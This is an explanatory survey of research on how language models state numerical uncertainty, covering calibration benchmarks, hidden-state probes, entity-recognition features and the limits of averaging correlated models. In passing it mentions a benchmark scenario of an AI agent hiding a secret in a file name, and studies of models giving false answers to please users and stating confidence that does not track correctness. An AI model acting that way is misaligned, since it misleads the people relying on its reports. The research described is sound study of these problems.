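In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested the distributions that models gave for quantities they are unlikely to have memorised. They took data on job postings, company finance and the health of US adults, and calculated 178 averages, most of them for randomly chosen subgroups. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Each condition had to shift the average by at least 5%, so that the figure for the whole population would not be a good estimate. Few of these averages can have been published, but a model that has learned how weight varies with diabetes could still use that relationship to help estimate the average in the example.

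Renda and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to express their estimates by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and giving its parameters. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, misread the units so badly that they left it out of most comparisons. They compared the models' estimates with estimates from a few records drawn at random from the right subgroup, such as five patients or five job postings. Most models had average errors no smaller than those of the five-record estimate, so the study's results are summarized as showing that a model's distribution is about as accurate as an estimate from five data points.

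That average combines fields with very different results. The table shows how often the best guess from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate based on a given number of records.

| Field | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

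By this measure, o4-mini's estimates were worth fewer than five records for jobs and between ten and twenty for health. For company finance, the number of records made no difference. One likely reason is that a few enormous deals dominate the averages, so 30 companies can be nearly as misleading as five.

The full distributions did worse than the best guesses. On health, o4-mini's best guess was closer than the five-record estimate three times out of four, but its CRPS was 1.17 times as high, so a minority of large or overconfident misses must have outweighed many small improvements. Its CRPS ratio was 1.01 on finance and 2.42 on jobs. Across all models and fields, the only ratio below 1 was o3-mini's on finance, at 0.99.

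The
 correlation between the width of a distribution and the size of the error depended more on the field than on the model. Wider distributions went with larger errors for health, but not reliably for finance or jobs. Part of the health result may come from the mix of units in that set. Cholesterol readings run into the hundreds and disease rates lie between 0 and 1, so both the errors and the standard deviations are larger for cholesterol. That alone would produce a correlation unless the analysis puts all quantities on one scale.

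### Why the form of the request mattered little

Renda and colleagues also compared three ways of asking o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution: its parameters directly, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. Accuracy and calibration hardly differed between the three. They also found no improvement from changing the temperature, reasoning effort or system prompt, and they do not explain why.

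All three prompts offered the same three families of distribution, asked for reasoning first, and reminded the model to describe its uncertainty about an average, not the variation between individuals. They differed in the form of the numbers. Changing the form can't supply knowledge about diabetes and weight that the model lacks, and it can't improve the width of the model's distribution if the model chooses that width out of habit.

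*Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) documents this in GPT-4o. When asked to predict a correlation with no information about the variables, the model answered zero in all 50 trials and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 46 of them. When asked what sample size it had assumed, it always answered 100. In a sample of 100 with no true correlation, the standard deviation of the measured correlation is 1/√99, or about 0.1. The stated uncertainty therefore described only the sampling error in a hypothetical sample of 100. It left out the uncertainty from not knowing which variables were involved, which should have made the range much wider.

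Changing the request does help when it makes clear what the range should mean. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts requested with and without a stated 90% confidence level. Stating the level raised coverage from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Newer models are still overconfident

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 similar questions about health, personality and pay. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (43% for Opus 4.5, 10% for Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning did not consistently help. Web search made results worse overall, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%.

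These figures may overstate the problem, because at least some of the prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage. In a published survey, that phrase refers to the margin of sampling error, which is often only a few points. A model that gave a typical margin would be reporting sampling error rather than its own uncertainty, as GPT-4o did with its imaginary sample of 100.

Coverage was higher in QuantSightBench, which asks for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about news events, such as a death toll or a supply deficit. The answers became known only after the models' training data ended, and the models could search a fixed archive of older articles. Coverage was 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76% for Grok 4, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for DeepSeek v3.2. It was above 80% for most models when the answer lay between 1 and 10, and below 65% when the answer exceeded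 100,000.

More reasoning improved coverage for some models. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, but GPT-5.1's didn't improve. The prompts in that comparison included background information for the models to reason about, whereas a model asked only for an obscure health statistic has just its memory to draw on.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model gave wider intervals when its estimates were further off. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can make the two appear related when they aren't. Suppose a model always estimated 100, with an interval of 80 to 120. If the truth was 100, its relative width would be 0.4 and its relative error 0. If the truth was 10, they would be 4 and 9. Dividing by the model's own estimate instead would avoid the problem.

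Users can correct overconfidence with *conformal prediction*, which widens the model's ranges until they would have covered enough known cases. Hobor and colleagues divided each error on known cases by the stated width, found the multiple that would have covered 95% of them, and applied it to new ranges. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and topic. But with only about 30 known cases per combination, the single worst case determines the multiple, so one wild error can make all the new ranges uselessly wide.

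### Ranges that ignore the requested confidence

A 99.8% range should be nearly twice as wide as a 90% range if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI adjust their ranges properly when asked for confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The test used FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions from a school science contest, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The share of ranges that contained the answer stayed roughly the same as the requested confidence rose, and was only about 65% for the 99% ranges.

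Epstein and colleagues suggest that in each run the model works from a random slice of its full distribution and misses the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a 99.8% range can't cover much more than 65%. Their remedy is to repeat the request and combine a low quantile of the lower ends with a high quantile of the upper ends. But coverage would also stay flat if the model habitually gave ranges of the same width at every confidence level. Repeated runs could help distinguish the two explanations, because the slice theory predicts that the ranges will vary from run to run.

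Results from a different task count against the theory, or at least against repeating the request as a remedy. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) used a language model to guess a user's preferences, then updated the guess as the user made choices. The model's stated ranges had to be made about 16 times wider before the system learned as fast as it did with a standard fixed width. If each range came from a thin slice of a broad distribution, repeated answers should have varied widely, but over eight repeats with varied phrasing, they were also far too close together. Either the slice theory fails on this task, or the full distribution is itself much too narrow, in which case repeating the request can't fix the problem.

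Averaging ranges over several wordings also hides disagreement about the centre. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the lower ends and the upper ends over three wordings to avoid picking a favourable prompt. For example, the average of "1,000 to 2,000" and "8,000 to 9,000" is "4,500 to 5,500", which overlaps neither range and is no wider than either.

### Tests with exactly known probabilities

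A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was correct, so measuring coverage and calibration always requires many cases. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this problem by inventing the process that produces the outcomes. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented rules that determine whether a paper is accepted, a company defaults or an AI agent hides a secret in a file name. A model reads a memo that contains only some of the relevant facts, and the rules give the exact probability of the outcome given those facts. For one memo about a submitted paper, the true probability of acceptance is 0.86.

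The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and stated probabilities. For that memo, an answer of 80% scores 0.01 nats and 50% scores 0.29. Unlike calibration, this score penalizes a model that gives every paper the overall acceptance rate. With 25 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for the other two worlds. But the test measures how well a model learns from those examples, not whether its stated confidence reflects the limits of its memory.

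In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text, on 92 problems that stated an event's probability or gave enough data to calculate it. On these same problems, Jev's average error was 8 percentage points when it judged a statement directly, 11 when it placed the statement on a ten-step scale from false to true, and 24 when it chose between "True" and "False". Porcedda argues that the two-way choice discards a hidden "uncertain" option and shares its probability between the other two. A correction based on this explanation halved the True/False error to 12 points, but Porcedda fitted it to those problems, so it may work less well on new ones.

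### Stated or sampled uncertainty

If a model's stated ranges reflected the probabilities it uses to write its answers, they would match the spread of answers from repeated sampling. Often they don't, and either the range or the spread may be wrong. GPT-4o was more accurate when it described public opinion than when it imitated people one at a time. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small Qwen model could correctly name most of the distributions it was told to sample from, but when asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 68%.

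FermiEval allows a direct comparison for numerical answers because Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the first token of its answer. These probabilities approximate the distribution that a very large number of samples would give.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token-based | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
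| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token-based ranges covered far more answers than the stated ranges at every confidence level, so the model's probabilities reflected uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. At 90%, the token-based ranges were so wide that they scored worse overall, but at higher levels the extra width improved their scores.

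For answers that are simply right or wrong, a model's stated confidence often does better than agreement between samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
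|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging the agreement between two runs with their stated confidence worked better than using either measure alone with eight runs. Agreement between two runs is a crude measure because the answers either match or don't, and stated confidence separates cases that would otherwise tie. On a mathematics contest with whole-number answers up to 999, agreement between two runs scored 0.83 and stated confidence 0.67, though this rests on 60 problems. On easier school arithmetic, which also has numerical answers, stated confidence scored higher.

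*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split on factual questions. Across GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on three sets of questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than sampling did in three of six comparisons, and worse in the other three. Sampling was better calibrated in all six. Collecting both measures is safest.

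A model's stated confidence partly reflects things that have little to do with the question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed who had written a text. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and rarely varied much, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 68%, with a correlation of only 0.12 between its confidence and being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. The confidence figure was a better guide to which model had given it than to whether the answer was correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was more closely tied to whether they later answered or abstained than to whether they were right.

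### Training the two to agree

Developers can train a model to state the uncertainty that repeated sampling of its answers would show. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to trivia questions and measured how much they varied in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating a figure close to it. The rank correlation between stated and sampled uncertainty rose from 0.03 to 0.67, and the calibration error fell from 42% to 7%. On school arithmetic, which wasn't part of the training, the calibration error fell from 32% to 3%.

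A simpler reward, based only on whether each answer was right, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (0.83 against 0.82) but left a calibration error of 16%. Training on the spread also has the same weakness as sampling, because it rewards the model for stating low uncertainty about errors it always repeats.

The training can also fail outright. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach the small Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were over ten samples. Nearly all the training examples had high confidence as their target, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% for every question.

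Arabi and colleagues trained in the opposite direction, changing the samples to fit the stated distribution. They rewarded the model for outcomes it had produced too rarely and penalised it for those it had produced too often. After training, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell from 68% to 4%, which was still eight times too high.

### Ignorance, overclaiming and invented ranges

A poor stated range for the small town can come from three failures. One is that the model knows nothing about the town and gives a wide 90% range to reflect that, such as 1,000 to 15,000. Coverage over many such towns could still be perfect, so detecting the ignorance requires comparing the model's CRPS with that of a simple rule, such as giving every town the distribution of populations in its region. If the model does no better, its ranges may reflect its uncertainty correctly, but they add no information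 beyond the rule.

Another model may be just as ignorant but give a 90% range of 3,000 to 6,000. This range can be checked against the model's own sampled answers. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a 90% range is about 3.3 standard deviations wide if the distribution is normal, so this one implies a standard deviation of 0.09. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.14, like those for the obscure town earlier, the range is too narrow to match them. When the answers are also too close together, as in *Agentic-Priors*, the only way to detect the overconfidence is to test the model on towns with known populations and count how often its ranges contain the true figure.

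The range itself is invented if its width doesn't respond to anything that should affect it. A user can test this by asking for ranges for a well-documented town and a made-up one, or for 90% and 99% ranges in separate conversations. The range should be wider for the made-up town and for the 99% level. Adding a relevant fact, such as the number of primary schools, should usually narrow it. Stated probabilities allow a similar check, because those for mutually exclusive answers should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models' confidences in the four options of a multiple-choice question added up to between 135% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

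Good coverage doesn't rule out an invented range. A model that wrote "half to double my estimate" for every town would reach 90% coverage if its errors were about that size, but the ranges wouldn't show which estimates were more reliable. If the widths vary, comparing coverage for the narrower and wider halves tests whether they are well founded. Coverage will be about the same in both halves if they are, while the narrow ranges will miss more often if the widths are arbitrary.

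## Reading uncertainty from the model's internal activity

A model that recalls a town's population and a model that always produces the same invented figure can give identical answers with identical stated ranges, but the calculations behind those answers may differ. Researchers with access to these calculations look for the difference with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from a language model's internal activity.

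### How a probe works and what it proves

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers known as a *hidden state*. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. To build a probe for errors, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, saves the hidden states, notes which answers were wrong, and fits a formula such as

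$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the fitted weights, and *b* is the fitted constant. This is a linear probe, though some researchers use a small neural network instead. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that weren't used to fit it. The usual score is the same one used for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is chance.

A probe's high score shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with errors, but that information may only be about the question. If a model gets most questions about 2025 wrong, a probe can do well just by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question's text and labels such as its topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by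 only 2.4 percentage points at predicting right answers, which is within the noise. Its lead was clearer, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the lead on that second task was 16.3 points.

A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could read both correctness and confidence from hidden states at several places in the text, but altering the states at those places had no effect on what the model wrote. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes.

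### Predicting a number before its first digit

Piskorz and colleagues built probes that predict a number instead of a yes or no. They asked Llama 2 7B to continue several series of numbers and drew 100 continuations of each to estimate the model's distribution for the next value. The probes received only the hidden states at the end of the series, before the model had written any digits.

Their targets ranged from thousandths to thousands, and in ordinary fitting the largest numbers would swamp the rest. The probe therefore has two parts. One predicts the power of ten, and the other predicts the value after division by that power, so 4,200 becomes 3 and 4.2. To predict quantiles as well, Piskorz and colleagues minimised the *pinball loss*

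$$L = \max\big(\tau\,(y - q),\; (1-\tau)(q - y)\big)$$

where *q* is the predicted quantile at level *τ* and *y* is one of the model's sampled answers. At *τ* = 0.95, a prediction that is too low costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when 95% of the samples fall below *q*.

The probe got the power of ten right more than 90% of the time, and its 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. It took 0.034 seconds, while sampling a single number took 1.59 seconds. Much of the spread in the model's answers is therefore already determined before the model starts to write, and a probe can read it at that point.

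These ranges describe the model's answers, not the true values. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's mean answer with a typical error of about 0.08, but that mean answer missed the real next value by about 0.24. When Gemma always answers 17, a perfect probe would predict 17 with no spread, whether or not 17 was correct.

It's unclear whether the method works for facts such as a town's population, which a model has to recall from memory. When a model continues a series, the evidence is in its prompt. Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's predictions of the model's output with simple rules, such as repeating the last value, but not with a model trained on the visible series. Their results don't show how much of the distribution someone could have predicted without the hidden states.

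Most of the experiments used Llama 2, an older model. Several newer small models gave similar results, though each needed its own probe. The probes also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained one on artificial series and tested it on real ones, its 90% ranges covered only 68% of the model's answers.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

A model's internal activity can show whether it recognizes a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a hidden state into a large set of possible features, only a few of them active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only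 on known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown names, such as the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, and it declined much less often than usual when they removed it. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it.

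Researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. A town often in the news for its football club could cause the same failure if its familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model gave a population figure it hadn't learned.

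These features are only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues had to change the hidden state by about twice its size, and Anthropic's researchers also needed unusually strong interventions. Even then, strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan.

Refusals are also a poor guide to a model's knowledge. Kazei found that pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state along certain directions replaced most wrong answers with the opening of a refusal, but the model completed the refusal only about a third of the time and otherwise gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left right answers intact, so the direction controls how the reply begins rather than the model's knowledge. Without any intervention, all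 147 of the model's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, though it also got two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for the second in Gemma 3 27B. The key position is the line break right after the answer. When they replaced the hidden state there with the hidden state from another question, leaving the text unchanged, the stated confidence moved towards the model's confidence on that other question.

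They also blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. When the model couldn't look back at the line break, about 21% of its confidence ratings changed, compared with about 10% when they blocked an irrelevant position. Blocking the question and answer at that stage had no more effect than blocking the irrelevant position, apparently because the model had already stored the relevant information.

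The stored judgement contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token probability did, scoring 0.71 against 0.75.

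Other work suggests that models hold useful information about their uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier tests in which probes scored 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It also describes a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in perpendicular directions, so either can change without the other. An uninformative stated range is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks better information internally.

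### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

A trained probe can predict the spread of a model's answers without sampling several answers to each new question. For *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question, labelled each question as high or low in semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe on the hidden states to predict the label. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The probes scored between 0.7 and 0.95 at telling high entropy from low, and did nearly as well using the hidden state from just before the answer began.

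One test supports the view that these probes track the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, the probe may have succeeded mostly by recognising yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to vary.

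The entropy probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on correctness when tested on kinds of questions absent from their training, by 8 to 11 points for short answers. They still did worse than actual sampling and, like sampling, they miss errors the model repeats in every sample.

Correctness probes don't have that limitation in principle, but they often fail on new subjects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions scored 0.18 to 0.47 on another set, HaluEval. Scores below 0.5 mean that it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the model's activity did contain information about correctness, but in a different direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a more basic failure, in which probes on early layers judged simple statements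 almost perfectly but misjudged nearly all of those containing "not".

Training probes on several subjects at once raised transfer scores for all five instruction-tuned models tested in *The Confidence Manifold*. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred between several kinds of factual statement but missed false answers given to please the user until the training included examples of every kind.

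Careful labels also help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R et al., 2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't succeed by using answer length alone, for example. After training on trivia, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on new question sets, though they also read the hidden state at a different place, which may account for some of the gain. They scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects and is therefore the closest set to the small-town example.

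### Can internal signals separate a stable invention from a stable memory?

*Too Consistent to Detect* shows that hidden states contain some information about repeated errors that is missing from the answers. The table gives ranges across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
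| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Kim and colleagues' comparison of detectors also found that probes have an advantage on repeated errors. The advantage is useful but modest. Suppose a model gives stable answers for 100 towns and 20 of them are wrong. If a probe has a score of 0.8, and its outputs for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 14 of the 20 errors also rejects about 20 right answers. Of the 66 or so answers that remain, 9% are wrong, down from 20%.

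Part of this signal has little to do with the answering model's memory. In one comparison, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states scored 0.825 on that model's repeated errors. When a different, smaller model with 3 billion parameters was given the same questions and answers, a probe on its hidden states scored 0.81. The second model had not produced the answers, so its probe must have been picking up how plausible they were.

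Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, and its internal activity then looks much like it does when the model recalls a fact. To find such cases, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name partway through the calculation and measured how far the answer's probabilities shifted. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did.

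For Llama 3 8B, 16% of the wrong answers were association-driven. Detectors scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. Training the model to decline worked for only 33% of the association-driven errors, compared with 82% of the others. Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by an internal measurement, so some internal difference between the two groups was bound to appear. But changing parts of the calculation that they had not used for sorting also affected association-driven errors in much the same way as right answers.

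In the town example, this suggests that a probe's usefulness depends on where the repeated number comes from. If the model always gives 4,200 because that is a typical population for a market town, its answer barely depends on the town's name, and a probe has a reasonable chance of detecting that. If it gives the population of a larger town with the same name, or a figure from an old census, its internal activity probably looks like genuine recall. Internal signals may therefore distinguish a number the model consistently invents from one it remembers, but they are much worse at showing whether a remembered number is correct.

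None of these studies tested that on remembered numbers. A direct test would use only towns for which the model gives the same figure every time, and compare those where the figure matches an official count with those where it matches no record. The two groups should be equally well known. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by detecting which names are famous, and the Karpathy case shows that a model can recognise a name without having learned the relevant fact.

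### What to do without access to the internals

Users of a private model can't read its hidden states, but they can imitate some of these tests. Ferrando and colleagues' rule classifies a name as known using only the model's answers. A user can ask in separate conversations for the town's river, county and nearest railway station, then check the replies against a map. If they are all wrong, the population figure is probably a guess. If they are right, the model has information about the town, but the population figure may still be made up, so facts closer to the population, such as the number of households, make a better check. Asking the model whether it knows the town is less reliable, since Gemma 2 tended to answer yes even for unknown names.

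A second model from another developer can expose errors that the first one always repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for population estimates, because two models with no information about a town beyond what is typical of market towns could both answer "about 4,000". A user with some technical skill can also pass the private model's answers to an open-weight model and train a probe on the open-weight model's hidden states, as in the 3-billion-parameter example.

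If the prompt includes documents, asking again without them can help show whether an estimate depends on them. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models passages rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. The models often switched from mostly right answers to mostly wrong ones, while their token-level uncertainty stayed low. A figure that appears only when a particular document is in the prompt comes from that document, which is the place to check it.

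## Turning the answers into an estimate

After these tests, the ten answers about the small town might be reliable enough to give a population figure in a planning report. They might only support a rougher claim, such as that the town has a few thousand people or is larger than its neighbour, or they might be worthless. Which of these applies depends mainly on how accurately the model estimates the populations of similar towns where the true figure is known, because a mistake the model repeats can pass every other test.

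### How much of an answer to use

The control questions come first because they take little work and can make the rest of the analysis unnecessary. If the model gets the capital city wrong, the prompt or the program that reads the replies needs fixing. If its average answers differ no more between obscure real towns than between made-up ones, its answers for the real towns are at best typical values for towns of that kind.

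The next step is to assemble a validation set of at least 30 towns like the ones in question, plus some villages and cities to test the wider range.

| Result on places with known populations | What to use |
|---|---|
| No clear link with the truth, even across villages, towns and cities | Nothing |
| A clear link across villages, towns and cities, but none among similar towns | Order of magnitude |
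| A clear link among similar towns, but an unstable ratio of estimate to truth | Ranking |
| A clear link among similar towns and, after correction, smaller errors on fresh cases than a simple rule makes | Level, if the errors are small enough for the purpose |

A link is clear if the 95% interval for the correlation lies above zero. With 30 cases, that takes a correlation of at least 0.36. But a clear link can still be too weak to be useful. If the logarithms of the estimates and the true values follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the chance of putting two randomly chosen cases in the right order is

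$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.36, a ranking puts 62% of pairs in the right order. That share rises to 65% at 0.46, the correlation Claude reached on software task times, and to 86% at 0.9. A ranking that gets 65% of pairs right could help decide which towns to survey first, but it's a poor basis for choosing which of two towns gets a clinic.

Estimating only the order of magnitude requires less accuracy. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, nine estimates in ten fall within a factor of 3.2 of the truth.

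Without any measured cases, the other tests can rule out a use for the answers but can't show that the answers are good enough for it. The answers may still do as a placeholder, for example to decide how many questionnaires to print for a first survey, as long as nothing expensive depends on them.

Even when the level is usable for most towns, you may have to drop some individual answers. To find a cut-off, you can sort the validation towns by the spread of the model's answers and check whether the errors grow with the spread. If they do, you can drop the target towns whose spread is above the point where the errors become too large. If they don't, a wide spread is no reason to drop a town.

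### Which average to take

The ten answers about the small town have an arithmetic mean of 8,060, a geometric mean of 5,370, and a median of 4,200. The stray 42,000 accounts for nearly all the difference, so the median is the safer summary of repeated runs of one wording. The medians from different wordings and models can then be combined using a geometric mean.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between answers. Suppose *k* models each estimate a town's population with an error of variance *σ*² on the log scale, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rσ*² each. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error:

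$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-r}{k} + r\right]$$

With *σ* = 0.4 in log10 units, a single model is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5. If seven such models made independent errors, averaging their estimates would cut the standard deviation to 0.15, a factor of 1.4. If their errors are correlated at *r* = 0.6, it falls only to 0.32, a factor of 2.1, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.31.

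The seven answers would also look more precise than they are. A shared error moves all the answers together, so the spread between models reflects only the errors they don't share. Here that spread has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *r*), or about 0.25. Dividing by √7, as one would for independent answers, gives a standard error of 0.10 when the real one is 0.32. A nominal 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true population only about half the time.

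### How much error do models share?

The value of 0.6 is realistic for at least one numerical task. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the differences between the models' ratings and a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. That is probably somewhat too high for the models' own errors, because any mistake in the human rating affects both models' differences.

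Kim, Garg and colleagues also compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore improve each estimate but make averaging them less useful.

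Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the variance formula in another form, since dividing *σ*² by *k*_eff gives the variance of the average. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The seven models in the town example are worth only 1.5 independent ones.

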